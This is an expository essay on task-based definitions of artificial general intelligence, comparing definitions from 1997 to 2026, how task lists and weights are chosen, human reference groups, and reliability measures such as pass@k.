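# Defining general intelligence as reliable competence across arbitrary tasks

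## What does it mean to define general intelligence by tasks?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general competence, unlike "narrow" AI such as a chess program, which does one kind of thing. People disagree about what "general" means, but most proposed definitions are either task-based or learning-based. Task-based definitions depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. Learning-based definitions depend on how the system gained its abilities, and above all on how well it learns new ones.

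In the simplest task-based definition, a system is generally intelligent if it can reliably do any task from a very wide range. Most of these terms need to be made more precise. The range might cover whatever a person can do at a desk, or every job in the economy. Doing a task might mean doing it as well as an average adult, or as well as the people who do it for a living. "Reliably" might mean nine times in ten, which is good enough for drafting emails but not for landing aircraft.

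### Some vocabulary

A task is a piece of work with a goal and some way of telling whether the result meets it: find the fault in this program, translate this lease, plan this conference. A model is the trained program at the centre of a modern AI system. Its developers adjust its internal numbers on large amounts of data until it turns inputs (text, images, sound) into useful outputs. On its own a model only responds. An agent acts: it takes a step towards a goal, registers what happened and takes another. The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, a memory and a loop to act in. (Older theoretical work uses "agent" more loosely, for anything that acts on its surroundings and receives observations back.)

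Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, describes a benchmark as "a collection of problems along with their correct responses". The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so 60 right answers in 100 attempts give a rate of 60%.

That number depends on more than the model. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the AI software, f₂ the hardware that runs it and f₃ the environment, including the people who decide whether the job is done. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the outcome even if f₁ stays the same. Scaffolds have a similar effect. A model's score may drop without its calculator or notes, though the model is the same. So a task-based definition has to apply to a whole working system, and a claim that some model "is AGI" is incomplete because it doesn't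 specify the rest of that system.

### The definitions, from 1997 to 2025

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland on how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud used it for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over from human minds in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He made clear that performing these tasks mattered more than having brain-like machinery. The systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, so long as they can "replace human brains in tasks" such as running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

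*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Shane Legg, credits Legg and Ben Goertzel with popularising the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) among computer scientists from 2001. They used it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the term's appeal to frustration among some researchers, who felt that projects like Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had replaced the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's research. Mitchell also says that as robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, physical tasks were dropped from definitions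 of AGI, until the term covered roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, instead used the whole labour market as the standard. In 2005, Nilsson proposed the employment test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes by fooling people in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and computer programmer. Nilsson later softened the condition so that programs only had to be able to automate these jobs, not actually automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

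*What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, describes how one might run the test by drawing up a canonical list of important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having the machine take them all. MIRI also acknowledges that probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs, so the test compares one machine with a workforce.

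Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would work for any machine, whatever its senses, goals or hardware. They distilled definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned it into a formula that scores an agent across all computable environments. Unlike the other definitions in this line of work, theirs doesn't compare machines with humans, because an IQ-style score only places someone within a group, and machines may differ from one another by orders of magnitude. It also differs in having the agent learn what to do from rewards, much as a laboratory animal does, because they couldn't assume that a machine understands instructions. They admit that this makes it hard to tell figuring out the task apart from carrying it out.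 That problem mostly goes away in the plain version of the definition, where someone gives the system a task in words.

OpenAI's 2018 charter has the best-known wording: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy and selects tasks by their economic value. Morris and colleagues object that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They also read the definition as hinting that a system must be deployed and earning money to qualify, though a capable system might go unused for legal or social reasons.

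Morris and colleagues review nine earlier definitions of AGI and draw six principles from them. One is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than its processes, so it can qualify whether or not it "really" thinks. Another is to require performance as well as breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGIs because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth isn't enough if a model that can do mathematics is not reliably correct at it. Their own scheme grades systems in levels. The "Competent" level, which best matches older uses of the word AGI, requires performance at least equal to the median skilled adult's on most cognitive tasks. The set of tasks includes learning new skills.

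The most recent definition in this line, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The standard is explicitly one adult. The paper defines human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, which would have everybody's combined expertise, and it makes no forecast of automation. Its tests, adapted from the psychology of human abilities, measure abilities such as memory and reasoning separately, since a system might get through an ordinary job by using its strengths to compensate for a weakness. This puts the definition at the edge of the task-based family, because it still judges a system by what it can do but uses tasks to measure the underlying abilities.

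The choice of definition can change whether current systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, applying five families of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition by task performance supported the claim. DeepMind-style levels, the psychological battery and Chollet's learning measure (described below) did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive for lack of data on labour substitution. Aguilera Briones picked the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the result is more a demonstration than a finding. But the explanation is convincing. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves unstated which humans and tasks are meant and what access and effort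 each side gets, and the verdict largely depends on those details.

### Definitions by learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) traces the split between the two families to the founders of AI. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1968 that AI was about machines performing tasks "that would require intelligence if done by humans". According to a later survey's paraphrase, John McCarthy wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

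Chollet sides with McCarthy and defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system starts with priors, the knowledge its designers built in, and gains experience, which for a machine is mostly training data. Its intelligence is how efficiently it turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks within a stated scope, and tasks count for more the more they differ from what it has encountered. If two programs play a game equally well and one needed a thousandth of the practice, that one is more intelligent.

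*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Pei Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that already has every answer, or unlimited time to search for one, doesn't need intelligence in this sense.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, uses S(t) for a system's problem-solving capability at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which that capability changes.

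- An ordinary computer program has S′(t) = 0. It is as good on its last day as on its first.
- A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so S′(t) starts above zero and falls towards it.
- An adaptive system goes on improving with experience, and S′(t) stays roughly constant and positive.

Wang calls S(t) skill and reserves "intelligence" for S′(t). Suppose two systems both score 80 today, but one has scored 80 since it was built and the other scored 20 last year. A task-based definition rates them equally intelligent, while Wang would call only the second intelligent. Wang cites IQ as support, since it was once the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age and so a kind of rate. But psychologists have since dropped mental age, as Legg and Hutter note, and a modern IQ score just places a person within a distribution. IQ is therefore weak support for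 the distinction between S and S′, though the distinction doesn't depend on it.

### Can a developer buy skill?

The main objection to task-based definitions is that high skill proves little about a machine's intelligence, because its makers can supply the skill. Chollet describes two ways to do this. The first is to build in the answer. If an engineer studies an IQ puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the solution shows the engineer's intelligence and none of the program's. The second is to supply data. For example, a lookup table could respond to any new situation with the action stored for the most similar one it has seen. With unlimited examples, the table could master any video game, but it would understand nothing beyond those examples.

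Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the team video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

In people, skill is reasonably good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. Either step of this inference can fail for a machine. Roitblat makes the same point as a matter of logic, and a puzzle from that paper illustrates it. The puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. One program might try every arrangement. Another might use the fact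 that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the cut board has 32 of one colour and 30 of the other. Both programs correctly answer "no", so the answer doesn't show which method was used, even though only the second would still work on a board far too big to search.

Chollet thinks that adding more tasks to a test doesn't by itself make it a better measure of general intelligence if developers know the tasks beforehand, because they can prepare for fifty tasks just as they can for one.

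Defenders of task-based definitions have a two-part reply. The first part, which Chollet grants, is that task performance is a good measure when people only want the task done as specified. Someone who needs a lease translated cares about the translation, not about how the translator became so good.

The second part concerns the range of tasks. A developer can build in knowledge, or collect examples, only for tasks that somebody has foreseen. If the range also includes tasks that nobody foresaw, this preparation can't cover it all, and a system that copes must be learning or adapting somehow. Legg and Hutter's early short paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes intelligence as the ability to deal with "some range of possibilities which cannot be wholly anticipated". On this reading, the definition already implies learning and needs no separate clause for it. Similarly,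 in the domino puzzle, including large boards in the range rules out the program that searches, without anyone having to inspect how it works.

Taken this way, the two families are close to each other. Bennett argues that adaptation in Wang's sense implies the ability to meet goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter. A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would be closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. Definitions based on learning also depend on tasks. Chollet's measure needs a scope of tasks before it can give a result, and Wang admits that tests are "inevitably about specific skills".

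Some disagreement remains, partly over efficiency. A system that needs a huge amount of simulated practice for each new task, but gets it quickly and cheaply and then does the task well, satisfies a task-based definition but rates poorly under Chollet's. The reverse case is a superb learner that knows nothing yet, which Wang would call intelligent even though it could not translate a lease.

It also matters whether the system or its developers do the learning. Suppose a company retrains its model every few months, and each version handles the tasks the previous one failed. Chollet distinguishes generalisation to situations new to the system from generalisation to situations new to both the system and its developers. By the second standard, much of the credit goes to the company. Under a strict task-based definition, all that matters is whether the system in the user's hands can do an unforeseen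 task now, so a later version's success doesn't count.

The reply also works less well for benchmarks than for definitions. A fixed benchmark is a finite list that developers can prepare for, so a high score may reflect that preparation rather than intelligence in Chollet's sense. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how open-ended the real range of tasks is. If most of the work people want done consists of variations on foreseeable types, a developer could cover nearly all of it with data, and the resulting system would be enormously useful but, by that standard, not very intelligent. Anyone concerned with what a system can be trusted to do should care more about the tasks the data doesn't cover and how the system behaves on them.

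### Is the term worth having?

Other critics accept that AGI can be defined but deny that researchers should aim for it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list six "traps" that they think the term makes worse. Two of them bear directly on definitions by task. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who share the word assume they share the goal, when they may want quite different machines. They also worry about "generality debt", in which developers use the promise of a tool that does everything to put off deciding what it is for. Advertising a tool for all conditions also makes it hard to test under standard operating conditions.

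They also think that financial interests lead people to choose definitions for bad reasons. Besides the charter, they cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is hardly a task-based definition, since a company could in principle earn that much from one narrow product. They want many specific goals instead of a single overarching one, with more people and disciplines involved in choosing them.

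Defenders mostly answer that vague definitions should be replaced with better ones. Morris and colleagues offer their levels as one such improvement, modeled on the standard levels of driving automation, which gave regulators and carmakers a common scale. Hendrycks and colleagues blame vagueness for unproductive debate about how far off AGI is. MIRI is less concerned about vagueness and points out that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had a precise definition of either.

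Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the first of these answers and accept that better accounts might ease some of the traps, but they still reject it. They oppose the single unifying vision that makes AGI attractive as a goal. They also argue that "intelligence" has such strong cultural associations that careful wording won't stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto it.

The defenders have the better case on specificity. A definition that names its tasks, its standard and its required reliability is about as specific as a goal for a general tool can get, and it can be wrong in ways people can check. It doesn't answer the complaint about pluralism, because someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and that choice is partly about values. But a definition can be useful even to someone who doesn't want general intelligence built.

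A task-based definition also avoids one popular doubt about general intelligence, because it doesn't require a single faculty, or even a single system, to produce the performance. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because different problems call for different abilities, and some of those abilities conflict. That may well be right about minds, but the definition only concerns performance on tasks.

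Most published definitions leave much else unspecified, especially reliability. Morris and colleagues review nine formulations, and the only one they quote that mentions reliability by name is Gary Marcus's, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" but gives no figure.

| Definition | Tasks | Standard | Reliability | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
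| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military work that needs human intelligence | Can replace the person | Open | Open |
| Nilsson, 2005 | Jobs people hold | Able to automate the job | Open | Open |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Goals in all computable environments | Absolute score, no human comparison | Only within an average | One agent, make-up open |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Open | Open ("systems") |
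| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Graded against skilled adults | Wanted, no figure | Open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Tests of ten broad cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Open, apart from a test for invented facts | "An AI", make-up open |
| Chollet, 2019 | A stated scope, with test tasks unknown to the developers | Efficiency of learning | Open | One system, developers' help discounted |
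| Wang, 2019 | No fixed set | Adaptation with limited knowledge and resources | Open | One system |

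## Which tasks must the system handle, and how well compared with people?

A definition based on "any task" must specify which tasks count. "Any" could mean literally every task, and the formula Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 is the most careful attempt to work out what that would involve.

### Literally every task

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost anything with a goal fits: chess becomes an environment that pays for checkmate. The agent's score, its "universal intelligence", is

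Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
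- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the "reference machine" that runs the program, which is in effect a choice of programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth.

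The environments need weights because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. With simplicity weighting, agents score higher on average if they expect the simple pattern.

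The formula penalises narrowness. Deep Blue earns nearly all the reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing elsewhere. It scores lower than a crude program that tallies which action has brought reward after each observation.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the Occam's razor argument for the weights. The weights also make the measure less universal than it looks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. A page of English holds roughly 2,000 bits even after very good compression. Any job that takes a page of particular facts to describe therefore has a weight of around 2^(−2,000), so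 the tasks people are paid to do have almost no effect on the score, even though the sum includes them.

Nobody can calculate the score, either, because proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop running. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time, and testing agents on a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that doing so was "not straightforward". José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, an earlier and related test, gave people usable questions graded by complexity (continue a, d, g, j), but these only involve spotting patterns, not acting on anything.

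The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected it to matter little for capable agents, so long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much it can matter on other machines. They consider AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. One can construct an environment in which AIXI's first move brings zero reward forever and any other first move brings full reward forever, then choose a new machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. On the new machine, the AIXI for the original machine scores at most 0.01, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at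 least 0.99. With a suitable choice of machine, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to do this by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the stationary distribution his method needs doesn't exist. So the most general definition available still depends on somebody's decision about which tasks matter, made through the choice of programming language.

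### What "no free lunch" rules out

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which state roughly that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. People often cite these theorems as a reason to think general intelligence is impossible.

For example, suppose a program is given two bits and has to predict a third. If all eight possible three-bit sequences count equally, each opening pair is followed by 0 as often as by 1. Every prediction rule is then right half the time, including one that ignores the first two bits.

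Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence can't exist. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. Chollet, in a passage quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), argues more broadly that the tasks that matter in our universe are far from evenly spread over all conceivable problems. Most conceivable problems are patternless noise, whereas real ones share a great deal of structure (objects stay put, sentences have grammar) that a system can exploit across all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't limit how many real tasks one system can do well.

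An AI can't avoid the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them, though Yampolskiy suggests this as another way around it. The combination is itself an algorithm, so its average performance over all problems is the same as any other algorithm's. The only way around the theorem is to weight some problems more heavily than others.

### Is generality relative to a set of tasks?

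*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that an agent is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a task distribution (the weight each task carries), a way of scoring and a budget of resources, so generality isn't a property of the system itself. The central condition is breadth, which requires the agent to reach a set score with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random according to the weights, where δ is the highest failure rate the definition allows. Eight further conditions cover such things as learning within a task and knowing how likely one is to succeed. Majumdar argues that if the tasks and weights are left out, a claim of AGI is undefined and predicting its date is a "category error".

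Much of this is right, but the theorems prove less than Majumdar concludes from them. The proof that the verdict depends on the weights puts all the weight on one task the agent does well, then on one it does badly, so the verdict flips. But nobody would propose a one-task distribution as a test of general intelligence, and the proof doesn't show whether verdicts also flip between reasonably broad distributions.

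Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can destroy generality, but the theorem needs a change larger than δ. If the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks, the theorem requires moving more than 10% of the weight onto tasks the agent fails. An agent that fails on only 4% survives any shift of up to 6%, so small shifts endanger only agents already near the limit. The proof that universal robustness is impossible has a similar gap, because it works only when δ is zero. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, a disturbance that spoils 1% of them doesn't by itself violate the definition.

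One of Majumdar's results counts against the paper's conclusion that every definition needs weights. For a finite list of tasks, Majumdar proves that an agent's lowest possible average score, over all choices of weights, equals its score on its worst task. An agent that reaches the passing score on every task therefore also reaches it on average, whatever the weights are. A definition can require this without choosing any weights. The standard is hard to meet, and someone still has to write the list of tasks, but it is well defined.

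Another claim in the paper is that no program can decide from an agent's code whether the agent is an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that might run forever, but the paper's agents have a time limit. If the list of tasks is finite, one can run the agent on each task and check the results, or estimate them from a sample if the list is long.

Anyone who claims that a system is general should list the tasks and state a budget. They should also say how much weight each task gets, unless the system does everything on the list well. A forecast that meets these requirements isn't a category error.

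### Four ways to draw up the list

Definitions usually cover the tasks people do with their minds. Morris and colleagues do the same, and treat physical ability as something that makes a system more general but isn't required. They allow that a system might need a body to gain some kinds of knowledge, which would make physical ability an indirect requirement. The system must also be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask a person for help. They want it tested on tasks that people value in real life, even if this means giving up tests that are easy to mark. However, real work doesn't divide neatly into mental and physical tasks. A nurse has to both make judgements about a patient and lift the patient, so a list of only mental tasks leaves out part of the job.

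Paid work avoids this problem because it consists of whole jobs, and wages and hours provide ready-made weights. It includes a vast amount of physical work, such as cleaning, building and cooking. Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the phrase "economically valuable work" in the company's charter probably isn't meant to include physical work. The charter doesn't mention learning on the job, but a system would probably need it to hold many jobs, since new employees have to learn a firm's procedures.

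Weighting tasks by economic value leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children, even though the same work counts when a neighbour pays for it by the hour. The weights also change with prices. If machines make some kind of work very cheap, its share of the economy may shrink, so a system's score could fall because it does that work well. Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" reduces economic value to a single task, in which a system is given $100,000 and has several months to make $1 million. Morris and colleagues find this narrower than the charter's wording and worry about a test that aims only at profit.

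A fixed battery of tests is easier to run. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten abilities but leave out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They test learning separately, under long-term memory. Gary Marcus's much shorter battery includes physical work. It has five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues remark that failing some of these may show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it isn't clear that passing all five shows that it is.

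Developers may also be tempted to design a system around a fixed battery of tests. Legg and Hutter give the extreme example of a collection of separate routines for standard IQ questions, which could score respectably but be nearly useless at anything else.

The remaining option is to let a judge choose the tasks after the developers have frozen the system. Developers then can't prepare it for those specific tasks, which addresses much of Chollet's worry that skill can come from training data or built-in knowledge rather than intelligence. Whether the test includes physical work depends on the judge and on whether the system is connected to a robot. The meaning of "frozen" determines whether the system can learn during the test. If it means only that the developers stop making changes, the system can still keep notes and improve from one task to the next. If it also means wiping the memory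 after every task, the system can't do the learning on the job that a good definition should test for.

A judge also needs some limits, because otherwise they could set impossible tasks, such as settling an undecidable question. The natural limit is to use only tasks that some reference group of people can do in the time allowed. The method stays open-ended within that limit. Legg and Hutter made a related objection to W. D. Smith's proposal that researchers keep contributing tests to a common pool. They argued that a definition isn't fully specified if its tests are left to be invented later. That is true, but leaving the tests open allows them to be unforeseen. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for a definition that promises competence at tasks nobody foresaw.

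### Average or weakest area?

Suppose two systems take the same tests. System A is excellent at office work but clumsy at other tasks, while system B is fairly good at both.

| | Office tasks | Physical tasks | Average with weights 80/20 | Average with weights 50/50 | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.675 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.725 | 0.70 |

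With 80% of the weight on office tasks, A leads by ten points. With equal weights, B leads by five, and the two tie when office tasks carry 60%. If each system is judged by its weakest area, B wins easily. Majumdar's proof left open the case where both sets of weights are reasonably broad, as they are here. With a pass mark of 0.70, only B would pass under equal weights, but both systems would pass under the 80/20 weights.

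Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally, at 10 points each, and add the points into an "AGI Score" out of 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These totals hide large differences between abilities. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, and 7 for reasoning, but only 4 for visual processing and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what it has learned. GPT-4 also scored 0 for memory storage.

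The ten abilities have equal weights to favour breadth, which is a sensible aim, but the total score still depends on that choice. Speed, which includes reaction time and skill with a mouse pointer, counts for as much as reasoning. If memory storage made up half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 32%.

The main objection to averaging is that strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth, memory storage, would score 90%. That sounds close to AGI, but as an employee the system would have to be taught its job again every day. If the overall score were instead set by the weakest area, the system would score zero.

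Still, the complaint applies to the progress figure, not the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, and a system needs full marks in every area to reach it, so the average and the weakest-area rule agree there. They can differ at lower scores, which people quote to show how far there is still to go.

The weakest-area rule has faults of its own. It gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, so it doesn't show two years of obvious progress. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the areas. If "physical tasks" is split into enough pieces, every system and every person will score zero on at least one.

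Majumdar offers a compromise, a tail score, which is the level an agent reaches on all but a share δ of the tasks. If each of the ten abilities counts as one task and δ is 10%, the score ignores a system's worst area. GPT-5's tail score is then 30%, set by its 3 points out of 10 for speed. GPT-4's is zero because it scored no points in four areas. The tail score shows the progress between the two models without letting excellent mathematics compensate for poor vision.

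The best rule depends on whether the user knows the tasks in advance. A firm with a steady flow of known tasks can use an average with its own weights. Someone who plans to hand over whatever comes up needs to know how badly the system performs in its weakest areas. The definition covers "any task", so a tail score or a weakest-area rule suits it better than an average.

### Compared with whom?

A score of 0.95 means little without a human score to compare it with. Majumdar complains that "human level" doesn't specify a clear standard, because people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools. The reference group could be typical adults, people who do the task for a living, or the best person in each field.

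Morris and colleagues set their levels by percentile. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters for tasks like translating from Portuguese, where the median adult scores close to zero and matching the median translator is much harder than beating the median adult.

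The scheme's second dimension runs from narrow to general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one narrow task. A general system is rated by the level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. "Most" could mean 51% or 95%, and that choice may matter more than the difference between the 50th and 90th percentiles. A system that matches skilled adults on 60% of tasks and fails at the rest could be a Competent AGI under the 51% threshold but fall far short under the 95% one.

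Percentiles also don't show how well people do a task in absolute terms. A system that matched the median experienced driver would be very safe, but one that matched the median amateur stock-picker would be of little use. For some tasks, a fixed standard, such as whether a program passes its tests or a bridge carries its load, is more useful than any comparison with people.

Legg calls the lowest bar "minimal AGI". On Google DeepMind: The Podcast, he set it at "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", which is close to what he had told the Dwarkesh Podcast earlier. "Full AGI" is far more demanding. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, it covers the whole range of human cognition, such as devising new scientific theories or composing symphonies.

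Minimal AGI sounds much like the Competent level, but the two standards differ. Typical people can follow a film, plan a trip and learn a card game, but they can't draft a patent. A system with all the typical abilities and none of the specialist ones might count as a minimal AGI, yet fall short of the median skilled adult on many tasks. Claims that AGI has arrived, or is two years away, are therefore ambiguous unless they specify which standard they use.

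### How much time, money and help?

Majumdar's budget has five parts: computing power, memory, number of attempts, elapsed time and use of outside tools. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave all of these out. They count success the same whether it comes from a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers. That is defensible for a theoretical ideal, but not for a system people are supposed to use. If a contract takes a lawyer a day and a machine a month, the machine can't do the task for a client who has to sign this week.

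How a system compares with people depends on the tools each has. Accountants without spreadsheets are a poor reference group for an AI system with one. Even small details of the software around a model can change the result. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The fairest rule is probably to give the system and the people the same deadline, a similar budget and whatever tools each would normally use. The test then compares two ways of getting the job done, which is the comparison an employer or customer cares about.

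### Don't these definitions exclude most people?

Yampolskiy says that the strictest definition of general intelligence excludes all people, because it requires an agent to be able to learn anything that any other agent can learn. For example, programs can predict a person's age, sex and smoking habits from an image of the retina, which people can't learn to do. Yann LeCun imagines cutting the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting them in a random order. The eye would still send the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Human learning works when inputs are arranged in the ways evolution prepared it for. Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence.

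That use of the word is consistent, but it leaves no name for a machine that can do what people do, which is what most people who use the term mean.

The more common complaint is about requiring an AGI to do anything that any human can. No human has ever met this standard, which would require a single system to combine Einstein's skill in physics, a grandmaster's skill in chess and a concert pianist's ear. Critics say this makes AGI look remote only because the standard is superhuman, and that a sensible definition of general intelligence should include humans, the only examples we have.

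A task-based definition can reasonably require more than an ordinary adult can do. It describes what a machine could be used for and doesn't judge people's minds, so people lose nothing by failing to meet it. A machine meant to take on arbitrary work has to stand in for a whole range of specialists, as Nilsson's employment test already required. Much of what people hope or fear from AGI, such as new science or new weapons, also depends on things that most people can't do. A definition that admits every system matching an ordinary adult may be fair to ordinary adults, but it may tell us little about those consequences.

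The critics are right, though, that calling a standard "human-level" when no human meets it invites confusion. Legg's split between minimal and full AGI is an easy way to avoid this. For ordinary jobs, an intermediate standard is to compare the system with a typical person who has had the training the job normally requires, and to give the system that training too. Most people can't do most jobs today, but many could learn any of a large number of them in a few months. This standard takes that ability into account and makes learning on the job part of the test.

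## What does "reliable" add to an average success rate?

Specifying the tasks and a reference group doesn't settle how often the system has to succeed. Most benchmarks report an average, such as "80% of tasks completed". That average doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, so two agents with the same average can differ greatly in usefulness.

Researchers use two measures to tell these cases apart. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

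pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a whole set of tasks, one calculates the figure task by task and takes the average.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Two agents can both average 80% success. An erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth.

| | Average success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
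| Erratic agent | 0.80 | 0.999997 | 0.17 |
| Steady agent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

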